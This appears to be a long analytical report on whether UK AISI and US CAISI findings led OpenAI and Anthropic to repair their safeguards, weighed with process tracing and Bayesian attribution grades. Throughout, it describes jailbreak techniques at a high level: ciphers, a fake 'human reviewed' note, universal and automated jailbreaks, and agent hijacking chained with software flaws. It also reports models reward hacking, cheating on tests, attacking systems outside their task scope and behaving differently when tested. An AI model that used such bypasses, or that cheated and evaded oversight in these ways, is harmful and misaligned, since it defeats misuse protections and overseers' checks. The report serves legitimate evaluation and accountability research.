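| Retest | None announced by 26 October 2026 | None announced by 26 October 2026 |

The private report is marked "unknown" because the published text doesn't mention one. The institute's red team, which worked on the published report, says it routinely shares problems with companies, so a private report is quite likely, but we can't tell from this when it was made. The attempted break-in has no row because the institute didn't name the model, so it can't be matched to a developer.

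The entry for the retest is based on AISI's list of posts, which shows no announcement of a repeat of the cheating test up to late October. On 1 December, AISI published results for two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, these came from a new test, a simulated attack on a company's network. The article gives no rate of cheating.

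### Did the newer models improve?

On the same day, Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety and security of AI models, published figures that could be mistaken for the missing retest. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker compares models on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, which is exploiting a weakness in how a task is set or scored to get a good result without doing the task. Gray Swan (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the lowest rates, ranging from 0.7% to 9.5% for five recent ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

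Other developers' models did far worse. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which draws on a TechCrunch article, gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It puts the lowest rate at 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios. (That doesn't quite fit the 0.7% in Gray Swan's announcement, which leaves GPT-6.2 Astra out of its list, but nothing important depends on the difference.)

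Comparing these figures with the institute's doesn't show that OpenAI's models went from cheating in about one run in eight to almost never cheating within five months of a critical government report. Gray Swan's figures are for the new models on its own scenarios, and the announcement gives no scores on those scenarios for any of the five models that UK AISI tested. GPT-5.4 might also have scored 0.8% on them, which would mean no improvement, or it might have scored 40%, which would mean an enormous one. Even if the two sets of figures are compared directly, they overlap, since the top of Gray Swan's range is higher than the rate UK AISI measured for either Claude model.

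The two tests also count different things. Suppose a model attacks a computer outside the scope of its task, gets nothing from it, and then finds the flag by legitimate means. UK AISI would count that as attempted cheating. Gray Swan's definition covers good results obtained without completing the task, so this run might not meet it.

A small change in a test can alter the rate. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes results in which the rate rose from 80% with the original prompt to 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer probably intended. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which used four scenarios on OpenAI and Anthropic models, also found that results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Anthropic has warned of a similar problem in its own searches for misbehaviour. A low rate may mean only that the testers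 didn't find the set-up most likely to bring out the behaviour in that model, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

Gray Swan's results are still useful for comparing models that took the same test at the same time. They are decent evidence that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models exploit scoring loopholes less than their competitors do. But OpenAI and Anthropic may already have been ahead in July, and UK AISI's report that month covered no other developer's models. Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI companies, although it says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what they report. If it warned a developer about reward hacking during private work, that warning could also have caused any improvement. There is also contrary evidence about GPT-6 Astra, since UK AISI found more unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in its September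 simulations than with earlier OpenAI models.

A proper retest would use the same hacking tasks, rules, tools and monitor on the new models. With 475 runs per model, a rate of around 12% would have to fall by roughly four percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The institute should also rerun the old models, because its set-up may have changed. In October it described recent changes to the security of its evaluations. If those changes limit internet access, models will have fewer opportunities to search for solutions, and the rate could fall even if no developer has changed anything.

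## How to tell cause from coincidence in a single case

When a flaw disappears after an institute reports it, the report may not be the reason. The developer might have found the flaw itself, heard about it from somebody else, or replaced the faulty part on a date set months before. To judge a single case, a researcher has to ask what each of these other causes would have looked like from outside, then check whether the evidence fits them as well as it fits the explanation that the report prompted the change.

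### Other causes of the same change

The most common confounder is the developer's own testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) credits both institutes with finding flaws, but it also mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing, by staff and outsiders, of the company's safeguards against biological misuse. With that much testing, somebody else may well have found some of the same flaws. If a company announces a repair without saying who found the problem, its own testers are usually the best guess.

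Other outside evaluators also look for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company's public bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding complex attacks. If that is right, a bounty hunter is a likely alternative to an institute as the source of a simple trick, but a much less likely source of an elaborate attack that took experts weeks to build.

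Incidents can prompt the same changes as findings. UK AISI published its report on cheating models on 21 July 2026. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it spent the following month making changes. OpenAI was also strengthening its security that August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. Any change either company made that month to stop its models breaking out of tests therefore has at least two plausible causes. A rival's incident can also prompt changes, since a developer that reads about another company's model attacking real systems will probably check its own test environment.

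Pressure from governments can be harder to see. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but didn't release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If a developer changed its testing that autumn to fit the framework, outsiders couldn't tell, because they don't know what it contains.

Government pressure can also make a company look as if it is punishing an institute. In September, two months after the cheating report, UK AISI wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report, based on anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. That is a better explanation than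 retaliation for an embarrassing report, because it would account for a restriction on every foreign organisation and not just on UK AISI. By mid-October the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Press coverage can have a similar effect, especially when a company is about to ask investors for money. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes Anthropic defending its safety record after a researcher resigned and accused it of gambling with people's lives. A company in that position has reasons to announce new safeguards regardless of what an institute has told it.

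Finally, the developer may have already scheduled the change. OpenAI gave UK AISI non-public prototypes of its safeguards, and Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its classifiers, the filters that detect and block harmful requests. Companies expect to change prototypes, so a change made after an institute's test is almost no evidence of influence. A researcher has to look at which changes the company made.

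Several causes can be at work together. In a 2019 addendum to his guide to tracing causes, the political scientist David Collier credited Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations don't always exclude one another. An institute and a bounty hunter might report the same jailbreak in the same week, and either report alone might have been enough to get it fixed. An institute can also change the timing of a repair that would have happened anyway. If the developer would have found the flaw itself three weeks later, the institute contributed three weeks of protection, which could matter a good deal if criminals were looking for the same flaw.

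### Four tests for a causal claim

Comparing many findings statistically can help deal with confounders, but it can't settle what happened in a particular case. For that, political scientists use process tracing, which Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the researcher's questions and hypotheses. It resembles detective work. Collier sorts evidence into four tests, adapting a scheme that Andrew Bennett built on earlier work by Stephen Van Evera. The tests differ in how much passing strengthens a hypothesis and how much failing weakens it.

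A hypothesis must pass a **hoop test** to survive, but passing doesn't prove much. If an institute's report caused a repair, the developer must have made the repair after it learned of the report. A company that finished the repair on 1 October can't have been acting on an email it received on 8 October. Most false explanations also pass this test, because many things happen after a report without being caused by it. The response must also address the flaw that the institute reported. If the institute reported that a model would explain how to make a nerve agent when asked in code, and the developer then improved the model's protection against stolen passwords, the hypothesis fails even if the timing fits.

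Passing a **smoking-gun test** strongly supports a hypothesis, while failing one weakens it only slightly. An internal message in which an engineer writes that she is changing a filter because of the institute's report would pass, since it would have few other plausible explanations. But companies rarely publish internal messages, so failing to find one is very weak evidence that the report had no effect.

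**The straw-in-the-wind test.** Evidence of this kind makes an explanation slightly more or less likely but can't confirm it or rule it out. The time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak increased roughly 40-fold, which is only weak evidence of the institute's influence because the companies' own work could also have produced the increase.

A **doubly decisive test** uses evidence that confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. A complete, dated log of who reported a flaw and why the engineers changed the code would probably provide such evidence. It would establish that the institute's report caused the fix if the report arrived first and prompted the work, and would refute that claim if the engineers had finished the repair before the report came in. BetterEvaluation, a website on methods for evaluating programmes, notes that evaluators rarely have evidence this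 good. A combination of weaker tests can sometimes achieve the same result by ruling out the other explanations one at a time.

Collier points out that the same piece of evidence can belong to different tests, depending on what else the researcher knows. Two flaws from Anthropic's post illustrate this. Government testers got harmful requests past Anthropic's classifiers by writing them in cipher, and found that a false note saying a human had reviewed the material could also get it through. Attackers have long used ciphers, so almost anyone's report could have led to a repair that blocks them. The false note is a much more unusual trick. If a company received one report of it and blocked exactly that the next day, the match would be close to a smoking gun. The match would be a straw in the wind if five bounty hunters had reported the same trick that month.

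### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the difference between strong and weak evidence more exact. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend a version that compares two explanations:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more likely the first explanation seems than the second before the researcher looks at a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are how much more likely the first explanation seems after the researcher has considered the evidence. Odds of 3 to 1 are the same as a probability of 75%.

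In an invented case, an institute tells a developer on Monday that people can get past its filter by writing harmful requests as crossword clues. On Tuesday the developer releases an update that blocks crossword clues. The report may have caused the update, but something else may have caused it instead.

Suppose the two explanations seemed equally likely at first, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. If the report caused the repair, a matching fix within a day isn't surprising, and we can give it a probability of 0.9. If something else caused it, suppose the developer was going to block crossword clues anyway, with equal probability on each of the next 50 working days. The chance of a fix on that Tuesday is then 1 in 50, or 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.02 = 45, so the posterior odds are 45 to 1, a probability of about 98% that the report caused the repair.

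Now suppose that nothing visible happened on Tuesday, and that five months later the developer announced that its new model was "more robust to misuse". A company that had taken the report seriously might say this with a probability of perhaps 0.6, and one that had ignored it with a probability of perhaps 0.4. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the posterior odds are 1.5 to 1. The probability that the company took the report seriously rises only slightly, from 50% to 60%, even though the announcement came after the report and concerned the same general subject.

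The answer also depends on the prior odds. If we already knew the developer had a team working on crossword clues, we might start with odds of 1 to 9 that the institute was the cause. The Tuesday repair would then raise the odds to 5 to 1 (83%) instead of 45 to 1, and the vague announcement would raise them only to 1 to 6 (14%). Fairfield and Charman suggest repeating the calculation with several different priors, or reporting only the likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own.

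They also insist on comparing an explanation with specific rivals and not with "anything else", because different rivals predict different things. In the invented case, the figure of 0.02 assumed that the rival was a scheduled update. But suppose that a bounty hunter had also reported the crossword trick on Monday. A matching fix on Tuesday would have a probability of 0.9 under either report, so it couldn't help us choose between them. If we had first given 45% to the institute, 45% to a scheduled update and 10% to a bounty hunter, the fix would change these to about 80%, 2% and 18%. The bounty hunter, at first the least likely explanation, would become the main reason to doubt that the institute's report led to the fix.

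Several pieces of weak evidence can add up if they are independent of one another. Five such pieces, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together move even odds to about 7.6 to 1. Five news articles based on the same company post are close to one piece of evidence, so together they would move even odds only to about 1.5 to 1.

The method's main weakness is that somebody has to choose the numbers. Fairfield and Charman concede that the choice is quite arbitrary for this kind of evidence, and they think the calculation is most useful for finding exactly where two people disagree. One researcher might think 0.02 is far too low because big companies release updates every day, and the two could then check how often those updates change the filter. Fairfield and Charman suggest a likelihood ratio of roughly 1,000 to 1 as the threshold for decisive evidence, so the Tuesday repair is strong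 evidence but far from decisive.

### Attribution grades

Most cases have too little information for a calculation, so it is more practical to give each case one of four grades. The private report and the publication need separate grades, because a developer can act on one and ignore the other.

| Grade | Private report | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| **Documented** | The developer names the institute's report as the reason for a specific change, or a record from the time shows that it was. The dates and the flaw fit. | The developer names the published finding, or the public reaction to it, as the reason for a specific change, or a record from the time shows that it was. The dates and the flaw fit. |
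| **Probable** | Nobody has said so, but the change came soon after the report and matches it in a way that other causes would be unlikely to produce. | The developer had known about the finding for some time without acting, and it acted soon after publication with no other likely trigger. |
| **Possible** | The change came after the report and concerns the same problem, but another cause explains it about as well. | The change came after publication and concerns the same problem, but the private report or another cause explains it about as well. |
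| **Excluded** | The developer had finished the change before it heard from the institute, the change doesn't address the finding, or the institute sent no private report. | The developer had finished the change before publication, or the change doesn't address the finding. |

In the crossword case, the private report would get "probable" as the cause of the Tuesday repair, or "documented" if the developer wrote that it had blocked the trick because of the institute's report. If the institute published its finding six weeks later, publication would get "excluded" for the same repair. If the developer then promised, two days after publication, to let outsiders retest its filter, that promise would be a new response and would need its own pair of grades. Publication would get "probable", since the developer had known about the flaw for six weeks without making such a promise, and the private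 report would get "possible".

The vague announcement five months later would rate "possible" as an effect of the private report, and also as an effect of publication if the institute had published by then. "Possible" is a low grade because it means only that the evidence doesn't rule out the institute's influence, which is also true of many changes the institute had nothing to do with.

Some cases need extra rules:

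- If nobody knows when the developer received a private report, or whether it received one, the private report can get no more than "possible", unless the developer says that it was acting on one.
- If the developer hasn't visibly responded, there is nothing to grade. The entry should be "no response found", because "excluded" would suggest that the developer had made a change for some other reason.
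- If a developer makes a repair shortly before a publication date that it knew about, publication still gets "excluded", with a note that the approaching date may have hastened the work.

A "Documented" grade means there is good evidence of what prompted the change. Whether the developer would have fixed the flaw anyway remains partly a matter of judgement, because it can truthfully write that a report prompted a repair even if its own testers would have found the same flaw a week later.

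### How much a statement of credit is worth

Whether a change counts as "documented" will usually depend on what the developer says, so it matters how far we should believe the developer. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published posts crediting the institutes with improvements to their safeguards. The British AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* welcomed the posts and referred readers to them for details of the repairs. Thirteen days later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced that the companies had described improvements made "as a result of" CAISI's work, and also linked to the posts. That December, British ministers presented fixing flaws before release as part of the British institute's normal work.

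Most of the detail comes from the two company posts, although two companies, two institutes and a government appear to agree. The institutes' announcements do not independently describe any repairs. Even the British institute's view that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger is public only through OpenAI's post. The announcements are some evidence, because the institutes knew what they had reported and would probably have objected to an outright invention, but they are much weaker evidence than a separate account by someone who had checked the repairs.

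The institutes and the companies also both benefit from the claim that a finding led to a change. The institutes need to show their governments that they are worth the money, and they need the companies to keep giving them access. Narayan acknowledged this dependence in October 2026, when he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement was. A good relationship with government testers helps the companies deal with customers and politicians.

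Fairfield and Charman suggest treating the fact that a source made a statement as the evidence, rather than assuming the statement is true. We should then ask how likely the source would have been to make it under each explanation. Suppose, again for illustration, that a company would publicly thank an institute with probability 0.9 if the institute had really improved the company's safeguards, and with probability 0.6 if the company had learned very little. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, the same as for the vague announcement. If the institute independently confirmed the story and its statement had the same likelihood ratio, the combined ratio would be 2.25. If the institute only pointed to the company's post, the ratio would stay close to 1.5.

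A good reply to this is that a specific admission can harm the company that makes it. OpenAI thanked CAISI but also admitted that attackers could have impersonated users of its ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic admitted that a universal jailbreak had got past its standard detection methods, and wrote that the discovery "prompted us to fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture". Such admissions may worry customers and encourage attackers to look for similar flaws. A company that only wanted goodwill could have praised the partnership without mentioning the flaws.

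This reply mostly convinces me that the flaws were real and that the institutes found them. It is weaker on whether the companies would have found the flaws anyway. Admitting a flaw is also much less damaging once it has been fixed, and a quick repair can make a company look competent. The companies chose which flaws to describe, and they published on the same day, so neither had to look careless alone. Readers can't check whether a repair works unless somebody retests it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* complains more broadly that safety claims about AI rely entirely on assessments by the companies or by vendors they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, given what the institutes publish, but the complaint fits most claims about repairs.

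More specific statements should therefore count for more. A case qualifies as "documented" if the developer names the flaw, says what it changed and gives the institute's report as the reason, provided the dates fit and nothing public contradicts the account. General praise is only weak evidence. The ministers' claim that testing gets flaws fixed can't be graded, because they name no flaw, developer or date.

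OpenAI said in its post that UK AISI had advantages no real attacker would have, including being able to see the reasoning of the AI models that monitor for misuse and being exempt from the system that bans suspicious accounts. As a result, the institute found some failures that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding. OpenAI had an obvious reason to mention this, since it makes the flaws sound less dangerous. But if it is true, bounty hunters without such access would also have had trouble finding them, so it is more likely that the repairs depended on the institute. It would also mean that the repairs probably prevented less harm than the number of flaws suggests.

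## Weaknesses found in safeguards, and the repairs that followed

The institutes' influence is easiest to see when they find a flaw in a safeguard, because the developer can fix that specific flaw and later describe the fix. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the fullest accounts of such repairs in their posts of 12 September 2025. In its 2026 system cards, OpenAI covers later models and says more about what its repairs did not fix.

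### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, including on websites where the user has logged in. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system was built, and the team then attacked the version OpenAI had released to the public. According to OpenAI, this work took place in July 2025 and uncovered two new flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

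CAISI almost dismissed the flaws in OpenAI's product because the product's other protections seemed to make them useless to an attacker. On further analysis, the team found that it could get past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

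OpenAI could probably act so quickly because the two flaws were in ordinary software (OpenAI calls them "traditional cyber vulnerabilities"). The attack required every part to work, so fixing the software flaws would have stopped it even if the agent was still as easy to hijack. OpenAI doesn't say which part it repaired. Neither OpenAI nor NIST mentions CAISI trying the attack again, so the only public evidence that the repair works is OpenAI's own statement.

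The private report still counts as "documented", since OpenAI names the flaws, credits CAISI with finding them and says it fixed them within a day of hearing about them. There is also a fairly strong case that OpenAI would not have fixed them without the report. The product was already out, so OpenAI's own pre-release testing had either missed the flaws or failed to get them fixed. Its staff might have found them later, but they might also have judged them harmless, as CAISI did at first. Publication is "excluded" as a cause because OpenAI announced the flaws only after fixing them.

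### More than a dozen reports on biological misuse

UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer. In May 2025 the institute began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse that OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and it continued through their release in July and August. UK AISI repeatedly looked for universal jailbreaks in a prototype, and OpenAI strengthened the prototype after each round. Their technical staff met about once a week.

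The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to three kinds of change:

- **Product fixes.** UK AISI found ways for harmful material to enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the product's configuration to close them.
- **Enforcement fixes.** OpenAI corrected faults in the way it put its usage policies into practice.
- **Classifier training.** OpenAI gave some of its classifiers extra training on their weak points.

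OpenAI also tested its monitoring system against universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found, some by hand and some with automated tools, and used the results to improve the system.

OpenAI doesn't give a number for any of these groups. It says that it "triaged" the reports, meaning it assessed each one and decided what to do about it, so a reader can't tell how many led to repairs.

Near the end of this period, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and its attempts triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would probably be noticed and banned before finishing. That is plausible, but the protection then depends on the bans, and an attacker with a supply of new accounts would be harder to stop.

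The private reports are graded "documented" as the cause of the configuration changes and the improved monitoring, the two changes that OpenAI ties to particular findings. The other repairs are described too vaguely to grade individually. The case that OpenAI would not have made these repairs without the reports is weaker than the equivalent case for the two flaws CAISI found, because the same safeguards received so much other testing.

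### Anthropic's classifiers

Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after the models' release, and Anthropic describes five kinds.

| What the testers found | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions that defeated early classifiers | Patched the weaknesses |
| A universal jailbreak that its standard detection methods missed | Restructured the safeguard architecture |
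| Harmful requests disguised with ciphers and similar methods | Improved its detection systems |
| Universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's own defences | Made targeted improvements to its filters |
| A universal jailbreak that an automated system had built from a weaker one | Was still using it to improve the safeguards in September 2025 |

Anthropic attributes the findings to "government red-teamers" or to both institutes together, so readers can't tell whether the British or the American team found a particular flaw.

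The redesign was the most demanding of these responses, because a new architecture is meant to deal with a whole class of attacks rather than block a single one, as a patch does. Anthropic says explicitly that the testers' discovery led to the redesign, which is enough to count as "documented", but it doesn't describe the new architecture.

In a 2026 post, Anthropic presented a new generation of the classifiers, which may have come out of this work. The new system evaluates each exchange as a whole instead of checking inputs and outputs separately, as the old one did. A first check that takes little compute examines all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more powerful classifier. Testers made 198,000 attack attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

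The institutes' private reports are only a "possible" cause of the new generation. Anthropic doesn't mention either institute in the post and refers only to further adversarial testing, which anyone could have done. Anthropic also had another reason for the redesign, since the first generation increased computation by 23.7% and the new one increases it by about 1%. It would have wanted that saving even if no government had ever tested its models.

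Publication is "excluded" as a cause of the repairs that Anthropic had finished by September 2025. In the last row of the table, it is a "possible" cause of any repair that followed. Anthropic had begun to use the automated jailbreak before publication, so publication can't have started that work, but it could have encouraged the company to finish it.

### Why repeated testing found more

Both companies gave the institutes far more access and information than customers get. OpenAI supplied models with some of their guardrails removed, its internal guidance on biological misuse, and set-ups with particular protections turned off so that testers could examine the others. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, details of its safeguard architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities, and the specific requests its policy prohibits.

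Anthropic also showed the testers the scores that its classifiers gave to each attempt. These scores help testers find weaknesses because they show whether a failed attempt came close, whereas an ordinary attacker usually learns only that it failed.

This access is more useful over several months than in a single short test. Testers get to know the system, and they can develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. If CAISI's team had stopped after its first analysis of ChatGPT Agent, for example, it would have reported two flaws that seemed harmless.

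Repairs also affect what later testing finds. Testers who examine a system only once will report an obvious weakness and may never look for others. If they return after the developer has fixed it, they can check the repair and have a reason to look elsewhere. UK AISI's weekly rounds with OpenAI worked roughly this way. In the joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, by contrast, the institutes reported several jailbreaks that worked but no further round of testing after a repair.

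Each new round of attacks was also a rough retest of the repaired system, so OpenAI's claim that its safeguards improved in the summer of 2025 rests partly on outside testing, though only OpenAI has published the result. An AI Security Institute post confirms that both companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but doesn't say which repairs withstood further attacks.

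When a developer works with the same testers for a long time, its safeguards can become too closely fitted to that team's favourite methods. A monitor that blocks every jailbreak in UK AISI's collection could still fail against an attacker who uses different methods.

### GPT-5.5: a repair that nobody could check

In 2026 the published findings on safeguards were mostly about hacking. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.5 that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI provided for the test, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent and used tools.

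OpenAI then made "several updates" to its safeguards, without saying what they were. UK AISI tried to check whether the updates worked but couldn't, because the version OpenAI had given it had a configuration problem. There is therefore no independent public evidence that OpenAI fixed this serious flaw.

OpenAI reports that its final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from a separate set of tests by outside experts. This is some evidence that the safeguards had improved, but it doesn't replace the missing retest, because OpenAI doesn't say that those tests included UK AISI's jailbreak.

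The private report is a "probable" cause of the updates. OpenAI made them after UK AISI's finding, describes both in the same short passage, and wanted UK AISI to check the updates, so they were very likely a response to the finding. But OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly, and the other experts' findings were shaping the same safeguards. Publication is "excluded" as a cause, because OpenAI had already made the updates when it told the public about the jailbreak. OpenAI's account was probably the first public one, since the company updated its *GPT-5.5 System Card* on 24 April 2026 and UK AISI's list of posts dates the institute's own article on the model to 28 April at the earliest.

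### GPT-5.6: jailbreaks in every round

OpenAI released its next family of models in July 2026 after several rounds of testing with UK AISI. The institute could see the exact wording of the safeguard policies, the reasoning of the model that checks for misuse, and live feedback from the classifiers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. These jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, which made them more serious than jailbreaks that get past the safeguards but make the answers worse.

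At launch, OpenAI said it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's wording is more cautious here than in its account of the four private organisations that tested the same safeguards, where it says it had dealt with all the findings before launch. The difference may only be in the drafting, but it fits UK AISI's expectation that the underlying problem remained.

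For these particular repairs, the private reports are "documented", as OpenAI says that it improved the system in response to UK AISI's findings. The general strengthening of GPT-5.6's safeguards is another matter. OpenAI says that they blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and there were several likely causes:

- The four private organisations attacked the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI changed them as the findings came in.
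- OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The best attack they produced succeeded in 10% of hacking tasks at first and in none after OpenAI had added further protections.
- The company added a new kind of classifier that watches the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something harmful.

In a later post, *Path to Astra*, OpenAI credits the improvement to the new classifiers and to better coverage of jailbreaks found by automated testing. UK AISI's reports may have contributed, so they count as a "possible" cause of the wider improvement.

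UK AISI published an automated jailbreaking method on 17 February 2026. OpenAI doesn't attribute any change to it in its accounts of how it tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so the entry for this finding is "no response found".

### How long it takes to find a universal jailbreak

British ministers have cited the roughly 40-fold increase in the time UK AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. The figure comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, and compares two tests. The table adds the two newer results from OpenAI's system cards.

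| System | Subject of the harmful requests | Expert time needed |
|---|---|---|
| First unnamed system | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Second unnamed system, released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Hacking | Often "within hours" |

Testers got past the first system's safeguards using a weakness that was already public, but they needed a new jailbreak for the second. Two tests are weak evidence of a trend, especially when the time needed depends partly on luck. AISI also doesn't say that the same company made both systems. It reports that recent systems differ greatly in how well they resist attack, so part of the gap could be due to one developer being more careful than the other.

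The claim became broader as others repeated it. AISI had compared "two leading systems". The UK government described the result as an increase "between model generations", and Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* described it as an increase across multiple generations.

The 2026 results don't show whether the trend continued or reversed, because there is no earlier figure for hacking. Six hours is slightly less than the seven for biology, but AISI had found that jailbreaks for other subjects were often much easier to find, so six hours for hacking could be a considerable improvement on earlier models. The testers' access also affects the comparison, since being able to read a monitor's reasoning should reduce the time needed.

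There is better evidence that some safeguards have improved. AISI saw significant progress in certain systems, especially against biological misuse, though it had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself, on the model without its surrounding classifiers.

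### Several causes of the same improvement

The longer times are only weak evidence of UK AISI's influence, because other testing could have lengthened them too. OpenAI's 5,000 hours covered three campaigns against the same biological safeguards that UK AISI was attacking. One participant in Anthropic's public bug bounty on its first classifiers found a universal jailbreak, so people outside specialist government teams can also find the kind of flaw the institutes look for.

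AISI gives the companies most of the credit for the progress, citing additional layers of protection, such as better safety training and live monitoring, and greater efforts to find and repair universal jailbreaks. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attacks. AISI judged that the effort and money a company had put into its defences mattered most.

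UK AISI's reports were part of the effort to find and repair jailbreaks, and their contribution may have been substantial, because one good report may be worth hundreds of hours of less skilled testing. But nobody has published the figures needed to work out UK AISI's share, such as how many of the flaws repaired in 2025 it reported and how many of those nobody else had found.

The same difficulty arises with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits the model's greater robustness to new training methods and to internal and external testing. OpenAI also reruns older jailbreaks to check that Astra resists them. If UK AISI's jailbreaks are among them, its reports will go on influencing OpenAI's models for years, but the company doesn't say whose jailbreaks it uses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the training relied on AI models OpenAI had built to attack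 its other models. To see whether the benefit was general, the company also tested Astra against attackers it hadn't used in training, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models had. OpenAI's own programme could therefore account for the whole improvement, so the influence of UK AISI's reports is rated no higher than "possible".

### The grades

| Finding | Response | Private report | Publication |
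|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Repair within one business day | Documented | Excluded |
| UK AISI: flaws in OpenAI's biological safeguards | New configuration and better monitoring | Documented | Excluded |
| Both institutes: flaws in Anthropic's classifiers | Patches and better detection | Documented | Excluded |
| Both institutes: universal jailbreak against Anthropic's classifiers | Redesign of the architecture | Documented | Excluded |
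| Both institutes: automated jailbreak against Anthropic's classifiers | Improvements under way in September 2025 | Documented | Excluded for starting the work, possible for finishing it |
| UK AISI: universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 | "Several updates" | Probable | Excluded |
| UK AISI: universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 | Work on the particular jailbreaks | Documented | Excluded |

On these grades, there is good evidence that the private reports caused repairs, but not that publication did. The conclusion about private reports holds up as long as it means only that they prompted these repairs. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies, but some of it is unflattering to them, such as OpenAI's admission that UK AISI couldn't verify the repair to GPT-5.5.

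The second half needs more care, because these cases could hardly have shown an effect of publication. In every row, the developer disclosed the flaw to the public itself, and in all but one it had already made the changes it described. Cases where a company announces a flaw after repairing it will always be graded "excluded", however sensitive the company is to bad publicity.

Developers also had few published findings to respond to. In December 2025, after testing more than 30 models, UK AISI wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

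A fairer test would be a flaw that became public before it was fixed. The joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 comes close, since the institutes described jailbreaks that worked and did not indicate that Anthropic had blocked them. Anthropic presented its first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, and in its own tests they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Publication may have prompted this work, but the timing fits the private report equally well, because Anthropic had received the findings before the model's release. Anthropic may also have begun the project for its own reasons. Both the private report and publication are therefore rated "possible" influences.

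OpenAI's cooperation with UK AISI in 2026 can be interpreted similarly. In its April system card, the company admitted that the institute hadn't been able to verify its repair to GPT-5.5, and in July it reported several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 with extensive access. The embarrassment may have encouraged OpenAI to do the next test properly. But OpenAI had worked with UK AISI in repeated rounds since May 2025, so it might well have done the same even if the system card hadn't mentioned the problem.

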